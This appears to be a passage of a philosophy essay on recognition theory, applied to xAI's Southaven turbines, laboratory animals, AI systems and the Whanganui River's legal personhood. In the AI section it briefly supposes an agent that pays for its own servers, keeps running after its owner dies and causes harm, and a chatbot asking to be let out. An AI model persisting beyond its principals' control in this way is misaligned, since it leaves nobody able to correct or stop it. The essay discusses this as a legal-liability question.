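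Supporters of the project stress its economic benefits and national security. xAI has invested more than $20 billion, according to Reuters' *NAACP sues Musk’s xAI, alleging illegal operation of gas turbines* (2026). Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, welcomed the investment as the largest in the state's history. Memphis decided to spend a quarter of the city property tax it collects from xAI in neighbourhoods within five miles of the company's site. In June, the federal government asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it threatened a data centre whose AI the military needs.

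On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case but ruled that the department could not end it (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026)). The department has since filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has that power (Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026)). On 30 October Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but held that this view did not bind the court and that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved rules. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or what it would have to do if it did.

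### Three kinds of claim in Southaven

The neighbours' *distributive* claim is that they breathe the exhaust and hear the noise while other people get most of the benefits. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, wears earplugs to sleep. A couple five and a half miles away use their garden less and invite relatives less often because they fear for their health. Fraser could count this as a loss of parity, since people who have fewer visitors take less part in social life.

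The size of the burden is uncertain. The 1,700 tons is what the turbines could emit, not a measurement, and DeSoto County, where Southaven lies, officially meets federal air quality standards. Local people also benefit from the tax revenue. But spending it on a neighbourhood's streets does not reduce air pollution there, and Memphis's share does not help households in Mississippi. The civil penalties the NAACP seeks, up to $124,426 a day for each violation, would go largely to the federal treasury, so pollution controls would help the neighbours much more directly.

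The procedural claim has the best evidence. Congress wrote that this kind of permit should come only after "adequate procedural opportunities for informed public participation in the decisionmaking process". The regulator called the turbines mobile, which allowed them to start before anyone outside the company and the agency had that opportunity. The first turbines had been running for about six months when the hearing took place. Warren County also got its hearing only after the state had chosen the site, but before the trucks arrived.

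The state line complicates the question of who should have had a say. Mississippi's regulator answers to Mississippi, but people in Memphis breathe the same air, much like the villager across the border from a gene-drive release. Unlike the villager, they share a federal law with the people who run the plant. That law, the Clean Air Act, lets citizens sue polluters, and the NAACP has more than 2,500 members on the Tennessee side. If the Justice Department could end such suits at will, residents would still have legal protection but could not enforce it against a company that the government favours.

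The *recognition* claim is that xAI and the regulator treated these neighbours as people who matter less. Honneth's account of legal respect supports one version of this claim. If the NAACP is right about the law, people near other major sources of pollution are entitled to the protection of a permit and the best available controls, and people in Southaven had neither. That would mean they were denied a right that others have, regardless of their race or what anyone thought of them.

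The claim that race affected their treatment has weaker support. xAI has twice run turbines without permits near communities with many Black residents, which is consistent with low regard for them. But the company may also have been in a hurry and wanted large sites close together, and it might have ignored the same rules elsewhere. The NAACP does not need to prove that race played a part to win its case, because the Clean Air Act requires a permit whoever lives nearby. Under civil rights law, it would now probably have to prove discriminatory intent, which the Warren County residents could not do.

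Fraser's question is whether the state's way of granting exemptions ranks some communities below others, and one plant is not enough evidence to answer it. Researchers would have to find out where else Mississippi has accepted that a turbine on a trailer is mobile, who lived there, and whether the regulator decided differently when wealthier or whiter neighbours complained.

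## Whether animals and AI systems can be misrecognised

Many theorists hold that only a being able to recognise others can be recognised or misrecognised. Under this *mutuality requirement*, a laboratory mouse differs from the people of Southaven, who can complain about the regulator and can respect it or lose respect for it. If the requirement is correct, someone who hurts a mouse may be cruel to it but does not misrecognise it.

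### Why recognition might have to be mutual

The requirement goes back to Hegel's master, who gets nothing from the recognition of a slave whose judgement he considers worthless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a king who threatens to punish his subjects unless they acknowledge his superiority. They do not freely confer any value on him, so their praise is not worth having. The argument runs roughly as follows:

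1. Recognition matters because it affects how the recipient regards herself.
2. Another person's view of her can do this only if she considers that person a competent judge.
3. Considering someone a competent judge is already a way of recognising them.
4. A being can therefore receive recognition only if it can recognise others.
5. To misrecognise a being is to deny it recognition that it was due and could have received.
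6. Only a being that can recognise others can therefore be misrecognised.

Honneth seems committed to the view that only beings who can recognise others can be misrecognised. *The Struggle for Recognition* (Honneth 1995) classifies forms of disrespect by the part of a person's relation to self that they injure, and people acquire that relation by dealing with one another. In his account, legal respect exists between citizens who credit each other with the ability to judge norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists of mutual recognition expect a recogniser to be able to see that the other person is free and equal, and that their recognition places obligations on both of them. It is hard to imagine a mouse or even a dog doing this.

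Ikäheimo (2009), in *A Vital Human Need*, follows Hegel in treating recognition as what separates persons from "mere animals". A mere animal, in this account, sees other animals only as prey, predators or competitors. This is an ideal type, and actual dogs do not fit it. Persons also live by shared norms, and respecting someone means treating her as having joint authority over those norms. Ikäheimo's definition of love is less restrictive. Loving someone means caring about her well-being for her own sake, and people can care about a dog in this way whether or not the dog cares about them.

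Babies are a more serious difficulty. Honneth's model of love begins with an infant that does not yet distinguish itself from its mother, and the psychologists he relies on in his later work think a child starts to understand its carer as someone with intentions at about nine months. If only those who can recognise others can be misrecognised, nobody could misrecognise a three-month-old baby, however badly they neglected it. Honneth could reply that care counts as recognition because it turns the baby into someone who can return it. This is plausible, but it requires only the potential to recognise others, not the ability. Some severely disabled children will never develop that ability, and a theory that excluded them from love would be hard to accept.

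### Honneth's indirect route to nature

Honneth (2006) discusses animals at the end of his lectures on *reification*, the Marxist Georg Lukács's term for perceiving people and the world as mere things. Honneth argues that we are involved with other people before we observe them neutrally. Reification happens when we lose sight of this involvement, either because another goal absorbs us or because we hold a prejudice that requires us to deny it. He compares the first case to a tennis player so intent on winning that she forgets her opponent is her best friend.

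Honneth would like to say that people can reify nature too, but he sees no way to justify this claim directly. He would have to show that treating nature as an instrument undermines something our social practices depend on, and he does not think anyone can prove this today. He thinks it may be "ethically desirable" to deal with animals and plants in a recognising way, but he finds no argument that a society must do so.

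Honneth extends recognition to animals, plants and objects indirectly, using an argument he borrows from the philosopher Theodor Adorno. Recognising another person includes respecting what things mean to her, and animals, plants and objects mean a great deal to the people around us. If I look at a tree and see only timber, I may be overlooking what it means to my neighbour, and in that sense I reify the tree. Honneth says that "recognition" has only a "borrowed meaning" here, and he admits that these suggestions are vague.

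The account works passably for a family's old dog, since a vet who handles it like luggage ignores what it means to the family. But the account leaves out the dog's own fear and pain, and this omission matters more when an animal has no family. Suppose nobody cares about a laboratory mouse except as a source of data. A technician who treats it only as that overlooks nothing it means to anyone. If she grows fond of one mouse and names it, her colleagues have a reason to regard that mouse differently, but no reason to do the same for the mouse in the next cage, which feels the same pain. A sewer rat might fare even worse under this account, because most people see it as a source of disease.

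Honneth could reply that his theory is not about what people owe to animals. He denies that reification is a moral wrong in the usual sense, since it is a habit for which nobody in particular may be to blame. Hurting the mouse could still be wrong for reasons unrelated to recognition. With this reply he would avoid condoning cruelty, but he would concede that nobody can misrecognise the mouse itself.

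Caprioglio Panizza (2022), in *The Reification of Non-Human Animals*, objects that Honneth puts animals in the same category as plants and things. Using his own theory, she argues that we respond to animals directly, much as we do to people, without first finding out whether anyone is attached to them. When a laboratory animal retreats to the bottom of its cage, shakes and makes fearful sounds, anyone watching can see that it does not want to be there. She argues that laboratories teach people to set this response aside. Staff speak of animals being "terminated", caregivers get training meant to reduce their own distress, and the scientists running the experiments increasingly leave daily care to others. By her figures, experiments kill about 115 million vertebrates a year. Honneth's idea of a forgotten response describes these laboratories well, arguably better than it describes most dealings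 between people.

Caprioglio Panizza also holds that we know animals are subjects through these responses and do not need to infer it from tests. This claim is riskier, because people also respond spontaneously to dolls and talking devices. She accepts that spontaneous responses are not always good, since some laboratory workers have reacted to animals' pain with cruelty. She therefore recommends patient, unselfish attention to the animal, an idea she takes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. But someone could attend patiently to a talking doll and still be wrong about whether it is a subject, so at some point we need evidence about what is going on inside the animal or device.

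### Laitinen's adequate regard

The Finnish philosopher Arto Laitinen offers a way to include animals such as mice among the beings that can be misrecognised. *On the Scope of 'Recognition'* (Laitinen, 2010) describes two ideas that are in tension. The first, the "mutuality-insight", is that someone's view of me counts as recognition only if I recognise them as able to give it. The second is that people want others not only to classify them as recognisers but to treat them adequately in the light of *all* their morally relevant features, such as their needs and vulnerability. A being can have such features without being able to recognise anyone.

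Laitinen keeps both ideas by separating *recognising* from *successfully giving and getting recognition*. A keeper who sees that an animal is in pain and responds properly recognises it, even if the animal does not understand what the keeper is doing. Giving and getting recognition is a joint achievement, so the mutuality requirement still applies to it. Laitinen therefore accepts something like the fourth step of the argument above for *getting* recognition, but denies that it limits who can be recognised.

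Laitinen (2012), in *Misrecognition, Misrecognition, and Fallibility*, defines misrecognition as an inadequate response to someone's morally relevant features. Different features call for different responses: respect for every person, esteem for those who merit it, and concern for every being that can suffer or fare well. These responses are owed whether or not anyone claims them, so both parties can be mistaken about what is due. On this view, the technician misrecognises the unloved mouse if she gives its pain no weight, and the mouse with a name has no stronger claim to concern.

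The definition doesn't specify how much weight the mouse's pain should have. A researcher testing a drug for a fatal childhood disease might say that she gives the pain weight but that the children's lives outweigh it. Laitinen's account requires her to consider the pain and cause no more of it than the test needs, but she needs a further moral argument to determine whether she may run the test at all.

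### What dropping mutuality costs

Adequate regard is a more humane standard than mutuality, but it loses much of what made recognition distinctive. Honneth used recognition to explain why people who feel disrespected organise and rebel. Mice will never do this, so humans have to make every claim on their behalf, and the mice can't confirm that a claim expresses what they feel.

The word "misrecognition" may also become too broad to be useful. In a 2009 article, Laitinen distinguished two views of how misrecognition relates to other wrongs. On the "bottom-up" view, some acts are wrong *because* they misrecognise someone, while others are wrong for different reasons. On the "top-down" view, every wrongful act counts as misrecognition because it is wrong. The top-down view makes it easy to include animals, but "the experiment misrecognised the mouse" then adds nothing to "the experiment wronged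 the mouse".

In reply, Laitinen suggests that all forms of mistreatment may form a single category because they affect how the victim relates to herself, as contempt affects self-respect. This might justify a broad definition for human beings. It helps much less with a mouse, which may have no view of itself to damage. For such an animal, it seems clearer to say that it suffers and that people ought to care. Talk of misrecognition adds something when an animal has come to expect a certain response from particular people and they fail to give it. Pihkala (2016), in *Recognition and Ecological Theology*, reports that Laitinen's framework allows for this, since a pet dog or a chimpanzee can arguably recognise others in a limited way.

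### Love, work and law in the life of Nim

Martindale, in *Recognizing Animals*, tests Honneth's three forms of recognition on a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, though the paper is mainly a criticism of how Schlosberg extends recognition to nature. Researchers took Nim from his mother as an infant and had a human family in New York raise him. He wore clothes, drank beer and learned more than 100 words of American Sign Language. He mostly sorted photographs of humans and chimpanzees correctly when asked, but put his own picture with the humans. As he grew, he became dangerous and bit his carers, so they sent him to a primate institute in Oklahoma. He had never been in a cage or met another chimpanzee. When people walked past, he signed "out". His owners later sold him to a medical research laboratory, and then to a ranch in Texas that was badly equipped to look after chimpanzees.

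*Love* fits this case best. Nim and his carers mattered to each other, and Martindale describes the move to Oklahoma as a betrayal as well as a confinement. Martindale adds that the carers had failed Nim even while they loved him. They gave him no other chimpanzees to live with and no large outdoor spaces to roam, because they were trying to make him human. Love in Honneth's sense includes attention to the other's particular needs, so affection alone would not have been enough.

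Some evidence suggests that failures of this kind do lasting damage. A study that Martindale cites found that abused dogs showed more aggression and fear towards strangers, and more attention-seeking, than 5,239 other companion dogs. Their behaviour resembles the loss of basic trust that Honneth attributes to people who have suffered violence. The study does not show that the dogs understood that anyone had betrayed them, since an animal can learn to fear strangers without understanding this. Martindale also suggests that well-loved dogs have self-respect. "Self-confidence" would be the better word, because self-respect in Honneth's theory means seeing oneself as someone with a right to a say.

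A pet has no more right to anyone's affection than a person does. But the researchers chose to take an infant from his mother and make him dependent on them, so they had obligations to him that a stranger did not. Recognition through love does not extend to an animal with whom nobody has a relationship, such as the unloved mouse.

*Esteem* is harder to apply. Martindale's best evidence is an experiment in which captive capuchin monkeys exchanged a rock for food. One monkey accepted a slice of cucumber until she saw another get a grape, which monkeys like much better, for the same rock. She then refused her next slice, and some monkeys threw the cucumber back at the researcher. Martindale thinks the monkey felt insulted, but she may simply have been disappointed at not getting a grape she could see. A chimpanzee version of the experiment is more suggestive, because the one offered the grape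 sometimes refused it too.

Even if the monkey felt unfairly treated, that feeling is very different from esteem in Honneth's sense, which depends on a society's shared view of what counts as a contribution. Nim swept floors and washed dishes in Oklahoma. He may have enjoyed praise for it, but he could hardly have known how valuable his years of signing were to science. Martindale argues that his keepers should have recognised this service and felt obliged to reward it with something better than a cage. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane proposes labour rights for working animals, including retirement and union representation. A retired police dog benefits from a good home even though it doesn't understand the concept of a pension.

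These proposals are sensible, but they mostly concern what people owe in return for work, and it would be dangerous to base an animal's standing on its usefulness. A pig contributes mainly its meat to society, and being esteemed for that would not benefit the pig. Martindale also hesitates here, noting that a hermit who does nothing for society still has human dignity. So esteem applies at most to working animals, and even for them it is mainly a reason for humans to treat them better.

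*Law* reaches much further. Nim was property, so his owners could sell and cage him, and this broke up his relationships whether or not he knew what property was. Martindale argues that nobody could have caged him if the law had treated him as a person. The philosophers Will Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson would go further and make domesticated animals citizens, with a meaningful say in decisions.

The law cannot give Nim the self-respect that Honneth thinks comes from having rights, because a chimpanzee can feel the effects of a law but cannot know that it entitles him to anything. This is no reason to deny him protection. States already give rights to people who will never understand them, and nobody thinks those rights are wasted. Having some kind of say does not seem to require understanding the law either. When Nim signed "out", he expressed a view about his confinement, and the law could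 have required someone to take it into account.

### Fraser's peers and the case of children

Fraser's theory looks easier to extend because it leaves psychology out. Kortetmäki, Heikkinen and Jokinen prefer it to Honneth's for this reason in *Particularizing Nonhuman Nature in Stakeholder Theory* (2022). Martindale applies Fraser's idea of nonrecognition to a major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which discussed the well-being of individual humans and the survival of species but mostly left out the well-being of individual animals. This omission could affect policy, for example if governments consider only people and species when planning for floods.

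However, mice lack the abilities needed to interact with others as peers. Applying parity to them literally would make even the kindest treatment unjust, because nothing could make them our peers. But if we don't apply it to them, the theory provides no standard for judging how they are treated.

The problem also arises for humans. Fraser requires parity for all "(adult) members" of society, and Martindale observes in a footnote that this raises the question of whether injustice can be done to children. It obviously can, and Fraser could account for this by saying that children are future peers, which is how she treats Amish children. This explains why a society must educate a six-year-old, but it explains much less well why the society must treat the pain of a child who will die of a disease at seven, or care properly for someone whose disability means that she will never take part in public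 debate. Removing the word "adult" would not help, because a baby cannot interact with its parents as a peer either.

Fraser therefore needs a second principle for people who cannot, and may never be able to, take part as peers. The obvious candidate is concern for their well-being. But if she adopts such a principle, she cannot exclude a chimpanzee merely because he will never be anyone's peer. She would have to identify another relevant difference or accept that he has some claim too.

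### Whether AI systems can give recognition

Most animals cannot recognise us in any demanding sense, though they can suffer, whereas AI systems can behave as if they recognised us, though nobody has shown that they feel anything. In *Geist in the Machine*, Magee (2026) built an AI tutor and used instructions based on Hegel to tell it to treat the learner as an autonomous subject. In tests with three language models, these instructions raised the tutor's scores by between 1.34 and 1.92 standard deviations, a very large effect.

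But language models also simulated the learners and judged the conversations. The experiment shows that instructions about recognition change how a tutor writes, and that another model rates the resulting conversations more highly. It cannot show that any student felt recognised, let alone that anyone was recognised.

A real student might well learn more from such a tutor and gain confidence. But if the system has no attitudes, it cannot respect her. It is a little like the king's subjects, since it treats every learner as autonomous because someone instructed it to. The comparison is not exact, because nobody threatens the tutor and many human teachers have instructions too. But a good teacher can come to respect a particular student and can also withhold respect, which is part of why that respect is worth having. The school might still be recognising its students through the software if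 it chose this tutor because it wanted them to think for themselves.

### Whether AI systems could be owed recognition

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that people should stop asking what an AI system really is. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers to solve practical problems. A community can also give a system only some of these rights and responsibilities.

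Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. Ships whose owners were far away posed a similar difficulty, so maritime law let courts arrest and sell the ship itself. A court could likewise seize the agent's money or shut down its software without having to decide whether the agent is conscious. This seems a sensible way to assign liability, but treating an agent as the law treats a ship does not mean that anyone owes it respect.

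Leibo and colleagues also imagine a family that lives for decades with an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. Her great-grandchildren might come to see it as an ancestor and feel a duty to look after it. This is another case of Honneth's borrowed recognition, since someone who carelessly deleted the system would wrong the family, to whom it means so much. On this account, nobody would have a reason to keep the system running if the family died out. If the system could suffer, the account would also leave out the most important fact about it.

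Leibo and colleagues hold that an entity's standing depends on whether a community collectively recognises it. Laitinen describes a "moral objection" to theories that make recognition a condition of being a full person. Such theories imply that victims of consistent racism or sexism would not be full persons, and so would presumably have no claim to a person's moral status. Leibo and colleagues could answer that people who call for a new status are making a political demand, and that communities can change their minds. But people who make that demand have to give reasons, usually about what the excluded beings are like, such as their ability to think or suffer. A community that refuses to listen can then be wrong about those beings, which is hard to explain if its decision alone determines their status.

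Laitinen's adequate regard explains this more easily and indicates what we would need to find out. Concern is due to beings that can suffer or fare well, so it matters whether anything feels good or bad to an AI system. Martindale points out that awareness might not be enough, since one can imagine a being that perceives the world but does not care what happens to it. Respect might depend on other facts. If it means treating someone as having joint authority over norms, as Ikäheimo says, we would need to know whether a system can hold itself and others to a norm because it accepts that norm, and not only produce sentences about doing so. The mouse calls for concern but not this kind of respect, and the reverse might conceivably be true of a system that could accept norms in this way but could not suffer.

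It is harder to find out what, if anything, an AI system feels than what an animal feels. Mice share much of our nervous system and evolutionary history, and they avoid what hurts them without ever having learned the word "pain". A chatbot has learned from large amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so it could ask to be let out even if it felt nothing. Nim had also learned his sign from people, but his keepers could tell without it that he wanted to leave, because he was a chimpanzee in a cage.

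## Whether species, rivers and ecosystems can be recognised

Rivers, species and ecosystems cannot recognise anyone, so the requirement that recognition be mutual excludes them. A dammed river, unlike a caged chimpanzee, presumably wants nothing. As far as anyone knows, rivers, species and ecosystems also cannot suffer, so they lack the capacity that gives a mouse its claim to concern. Schlosberg nevertheless argues that people can misrecognise them. He distinguishes environmental justice, which is justice among humans over matters such as pollution, from *ecological justice*, which humans owe to non-human nature.

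### Schlosberg's argument

Schlosberg accepts that misrecognition can injure people psychologically as well as in their status. For nature he keeps only status. Martindale quotes him as wanting a theory without "any hint of psychology", partly because sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, covers too little of nature. An ethic based on sentience would protect a woodrat, but not the sagebrush around it or woodrats as a species. His argument runs roughly as follows:

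1. Misrecognition can consist entirely in low status, so its victim need not feel it.
2. Anything with needs, agency and integrity of its own deserves a higher status than that of a mere resource.
3. Animals, plants, species and ecosystems have all of these.
4. Human institutions often treat them as mere resources.
5. Those institutions therefore misrecognise them.

"Integrity" here means the capacity of a living thing or system to develop and regulate itself. A wetland has integrity if floods, silt and plants sustain it without human management. Schlosberg also applies Fraser's three cultural injustices to nature. Kortetmäki's *Recognition of nature* gives an example of each: economic arguments regularly defeating environmental ones (domination), planners forgetting about ecology (nonrecognition), and people disparaging nature (disrespect).

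The first premise comes from Fraser, though she applies it only to people. The second is more contentious because it makes needs, agency and integrity grounds for justice even in beings that aren't aware of anything.

### The cat and the houseplant

Martindale imagines someone who goes on a long holiday without arranging water for her cat or houseplant. Both need water and slowly die of thirst, so the two injustices look alike on Schlosberg's account. But the cat licks damp surfaces, claws at the door and may feel abandoned, whereas the plant, on the usual assumption, feels nothing. Martindale argues that a need matters differently when somebody feels it, without denying that people could owe justice to plants.

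Schlosberg could reply that two wrongs of the same kind can differ in seriousness, as stealing a pen differs from stealing a house. He would then have to explain why the cat's death is worse. The obvious answer is that the cat suffers, but that answer relies on the psychology he wanted to leave out.

Theorists also disagree about whether nature has agency. Schlosberg follows the political theorist John Dryzek, who treated floods, fires and disappearing tigers as nature's way of communicating that something is wrong. Another theorist, Graham Smith, objected that these are "meanings for humanity", since people can learn something from a flood that means nothing to the river. Martindale points out that Smith's objection does not apply to a cow that jumps a fence to escape a slaughterhouse, because getting away matters to the cow. Dryzek and Jonathan Pickering later reserved "agency" for beings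 that can think before they act, such as octopuses and crows.

### Whether a gazelle flourishes when a tiger eats it

Nussbaum's version of the capabilities approach also includes animals, but only sentient ones. She bases their claims on *dignity*, by which she means deserving "end-like treatment rather than means-like use". In her view, animals have dignity because they pursue goals they themselves value. Schlosberg thought she meant self-respect, which few animals could have, and proposed replacing dignity with integrity, which would also apply to species and ecosystems. Martindale shows that Schlosberg had misread her. Schlosberg later acknowledged what she meant, but still avoids the word "dignity" because other writers use it to mean self-respect.

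The choice between dignity and integrity affects what we say about predators. Schlosberg writes that gazelles can breed in social groups or become food for tigers, and that either outcome is "a particular form of flourishing". The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps replies that a painful death does not help the individual gazelle to flourish, just as forced labour did not help individual Roman slaves to flourish even though their society depended on it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that once an animal has a point of view, its good is no longer whatever benefits its species or its genes.

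Cripps and Korsgaard are right that being eaten is bad for the gazelle, although it doesn't follow that the tiger does wrong or that rangers should stop it. Schlosberg could concede that the ecosystem flourishes at the gazelle's expense. But he also defends eating meat from small, humane farms, arguing that providing food is one of an animal's functions. If being eaten is bad for the gazelle, it is bad for a pig too, and the pig's function does not justify killing it. Martindale adds that most people, unlike tigers, don't need meat.

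### What individual welfare misses

Schlosberg's best reply is that a theory concerned only with individual welfare overlooks some losses. Suppose only 40 birds of a solitary, flightless species survive. Keepers house each one in its own comfortable aviary, where it lives a long and healthy life but never breeds. No bird suffers, yet the species disappears when the last one dies of old age. Nussbaum's account of dignity might support a complaint if the birds wanted to mate, but the loss of the species seems separate from any wrong done to them.

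One can accept that this is a loss and still doubt that anybody has wronged the species. If a cathedral burns down, something valuable is lost, but nobody has wronged the cathedral. Schlosberg could answer that species and wetlands maintain themselves, unlike a cathedral. Some conditions sustain them and others destroy them, so we can say what is good or bad for them without mentioning human purposes. It seems reasonable to say that they have interests in this sense, but that does not show how much those interests count. Malaria parasites also maintain themselves, and few people think we would wrong them by eradicating them.

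It can also be hard to tell whether an ecosystem has been harmed or has only changed. A dam destroys a stretch of river but creates a lake, which may regulate itself well. Martindale argues that climate change makes an ecosystem's proper functioning even less clear, and suggests taking guidance from what the animals in it want. That may help if the animals clearly do better in a river than in a lake, but it helps much less if only a rare plant is at stake.

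Laitinen's idea of adequate regard offers a way to avoid part of this dispute. Kortetmäki notes that, on Laitinen's account, people can recognise almost anything with morally relevant features, including works of art and areas of wilderness. They can certainly recognise a river in that sense. But recognising a painting is not a matter of justice to the painting, so a defender of ecological justice must also show that recognising a river is a matter of justice to the river.

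### Parity for a being that cannot argue

Kortetmäki criticises Schlosberg for using "recognition" in several senses without separating them, and for never explaining what equal status would mean for nature. Fraser's participatory parity cannot apply directly to a river or a mouse. Kortetmäki therefore redefines the community as a *social-ecological system*, which includes people, other living things and the relations among them, and treats speech as only one of many ways of interacting in it. She tentatively defines equal status as an equal opportunity for different forms of life to have relations that do not subjugate, disparage or exploit them. They should also be able to live mainly in ways characteristic of their kind.

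Her example is artificial light. People can easily ignore how much darkness matters to nocturnal animals, because it matters much less to us. A town that leaves bright lights on all night beside a wood misrecognises these animals, even if nobody in the town dislikes them.

Kortetmäki keeps Fraser's two conditions. The objective condition fails if people take so much land, or pollute it so badly, that other forms of life can no longer survive there. The intersubjective condition fails if schools and governments present nature only as a resource. A town that protects a wood for its timber could meet the objective condition and still fail the intersubjective one.

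This is much more definite than Schlosberg's account, but it is hard to see how it is still about participation. Kortetmäki thinks that for many wild animals, a good relationship with humans means having little to do with them. She mentions cougars on Vancouver Island, where keeping people and cougars apart may be best for both. Fraser allows the Amish to withdraw from society, but she assumes they could take part if they wanted to. Kortetmäki is not sure whether her model applies Fraser's theory or replaces it.

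The model is also hard to apply to conflicts. Kortetmäki borrows Fraser's rule that a group cannot claim recognition for practices that deny parity to others. This works for a company that wants to keep clearing forests, because the company could do something else, but a mosquito that carries malaria cannot change how it feeds. Kortetmäki leaves such cases to local deliberation among people willing to coexist with nature, but this doesn't settle whether using a gene drive to eliminate the mosquito would be unjust.

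### Dobson on what counts as a voice

Dobson thinks Schlosberg's approach is only *affirmative* in Fraser's sense. It gives nature a higher value but leaves humans as the standard, since nature qualifies by sharing features with humans. A *transformative* approach would change the criteria for recognition. Dobson's proposal, as Pihkala summarises it, starts from the philosopher John Dewey's idea that politics forms around problems. When people deal with a problem that involves other species, they may discover unexpected resemblances to those species. They may also change their minds about what counts as a voice, which Dobson suggests could include stranded whales.

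The suggestion is useful if it makes a government investigate the stranding, and Dobson is right that institutions designed around speech easily miss such evidence. But the stranding alone does not show whether illness, naval sonar or a navigational error caused it. Somebody has to interpret what happened, and other people may disagree. Widening the meaning of "voice" therefore does not remove the need for human representatives.

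### Proxies and their mistakes

The legal scholar Christopher Stone discussed custodians for nature in his essay "Should Trees Have Standing?", and several countries have since given natural features legal rights or representatives. A representative can be wrong about facts, such as how much water a river's eels need, or about what to aim for. One representative may want to restore the river to its condition two centuries ago, while another wants to keep the introduced trout that anglers enjoy. Either may also favour whoever appointed them.

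A river cannot correct its proxy the way a grown child might call a former guardian to account, or a dog can refuse food its owner thinks is good for it. But Pihkala writes that places respond to how people treat them, as when animals disappear or rivers begin to smell. Such changes can expose factual mistakes but are less help with mistakes about aims. A river full of healthy trout, for example, does not show whether the trout ought to be there. Other people have to correct mistakes of that kind, so it matters who can challenge or dismiss a proxy.

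### The Whanganui River's representatives

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled historical claims by Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river. (An *iwi* is a people or tribe, made up of smaller groups called *hapū*.) The Act recognises Te Awa Tupua as a living whole and a legal person. Te Awa Tupua comprises the river from the mountains to the sea, with "all its physical and metaphysical elements".

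Two people jointly hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, which acts in the river's name. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. They must act in the river's interests and consistently with four values, which critics can use to judge them. One value is that the small and large streams form a single river, so the two could not easily defend harming a tributary to improve the main channel.

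Office holders serve three-year terms, and neither the government nor the iwi can remove one without the other's agreement. This protects them from a minister who dislikes their advice, but it also makes a poor representative harder to remove. They publish an annual report with audited accounts and must report to the iwi and hapū. The iwi and local councils appoint some members of an advisory group. These are sensible checks against incompetence and secrecy, but they are weaker if the government and the iwi both want a development that would harm the river, because neither would then have much reason to remove the representatives.

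There is still little evidence of how the arrangement works in practice. Gerrard Albert, who chaired the trust that represents Whanganui Iwi, told the NZ Herald that its first tests were the removal of powerlines across the river and a change to the consent for a cycle bridge. Neither shows what would happen if the representatives opposed a large project. Ireland (2021), in *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa*, found that after four years nobody had studied the Act's practical effects. She examined how it had influenced business owners, planners and government bodies, and discussed constraints on implementing it and tension with the ordinary planning process. Her study was about decisions, so it provides no evidence on whether the water is cleaner.

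Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink (2024), in *Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River*, also think earlier writers paid too much attention to the idea of personhood and too little to practice. They studied the redevelopment of the port and the group that prepares a strategy for the river. The Act allows this group 17 members, of whom up to six represent iwi. Others represent councils, farming, tourism and Genesis Energy, the company that runs the Tongariro Power Scheme. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs 75% of the votes. When all 17 vote, six iwi members voting together could therefore block a proposal but could not pass one on their own.

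The group's purpose is to advance the river's health, yet the power scheme diverts water from the river's headwaters. There is good reason to hear from the company, because its representative knows a great deal about the diversion. But the representative also has an interest in continuing it, which is a good reason to have separate people who speak only for the river.

### What the Act means for a dam or a plant

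Suppose a company wants to build a small hydroelectric dam on the Whanganui. It does not need the representatives' consent to take, dam or divert the water, because the Act gives the river no ownership of water. It does need a resource consent, normally from a council. The council decides whether to treat the representatives as an affected party. It must have "particular regard" to the river's status and values and explain how it has done so. It may treat them as decisive, but it doesn't have to. (When councils write their general plans, they have a stronger duty to "recognise and provide for" both.)

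The representatives have more power over the riverbed. The Act transferred the Crown's parts of the bed to the river, so the company may need their permission to build there. Nobody can sell this land, and any lease must run for less than 35 years. But the Crown can still take a limited interest in it for public works, after involving the representatives in the proposal. In national parks and other conservation areas, the authorities that managed the bed before 2017 still do.

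A factory on private land beside the river would be easier to approve. Discharging waste into the water counts as using water, so the factory would need the representatives' consent only if it also used the riverbed.

The Act also leaves existing consents in place, including those for the power scheme. The Crown admits in the Act that it failed to consult Whanganui Iwi about the scheme and that the diversion still causes them distress. Legal personhood has therefore given the river a public representative and some of a landowner's powers, but has not restored the diverted water.

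Even the river's voice depends partly on other laws. The duty to have particular regard to the river applies to decisions under the Resource Management Act 1991, which the government is replacing. A parliamentary committee reported back on the two replacement bills in July 2026, according to the National Party's *Better planning for growth and environment* (2026). In Waikato-Tainui's *River iwi welcome landmark decision as a critical step*, iwi of another river, the Waikato, complain that the bills would weaken the protection in their own settlement.

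### The river or the relationship

One could read the Act as an example of Honneth's borrowed recognition, in which the river matters because it means so much to Whanganui Iwi. This reading has some support in the text, where the Crown acknowledges that the river's status is based on the customs and knowledge of Whanganui Iwi, and calls their relationship with it a *taonga*, or treasure. Kortetmäki argues instead that the law recognises nature itself, even though Māori people spoke for it, because the river has its own legal status.

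The Act recognises both the river itself and the iwi's relationship with it, and this makes a practical difference. Suppose most of the iwi came to support the dam because it would bring them jobs and income. If the law recognised only their relationship with the river, much of the objection would disappear. Under the Act, the river's representatives would still have to act in its interests. Even if they approved the dam, the council would have to consider the effects on the river, although it normally disregards effects on people who have given written approval. This helps protect the river when its representatives are mistaken or under pressure.

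The opposite can happen too. A plant might divert water through another catchment and return it just as clean. An ecologist might find no damage, but the iwi might consider the diversion a serious wrong under their customary law. The council would have to consider this, because the river's status includes its metaphysical elements.

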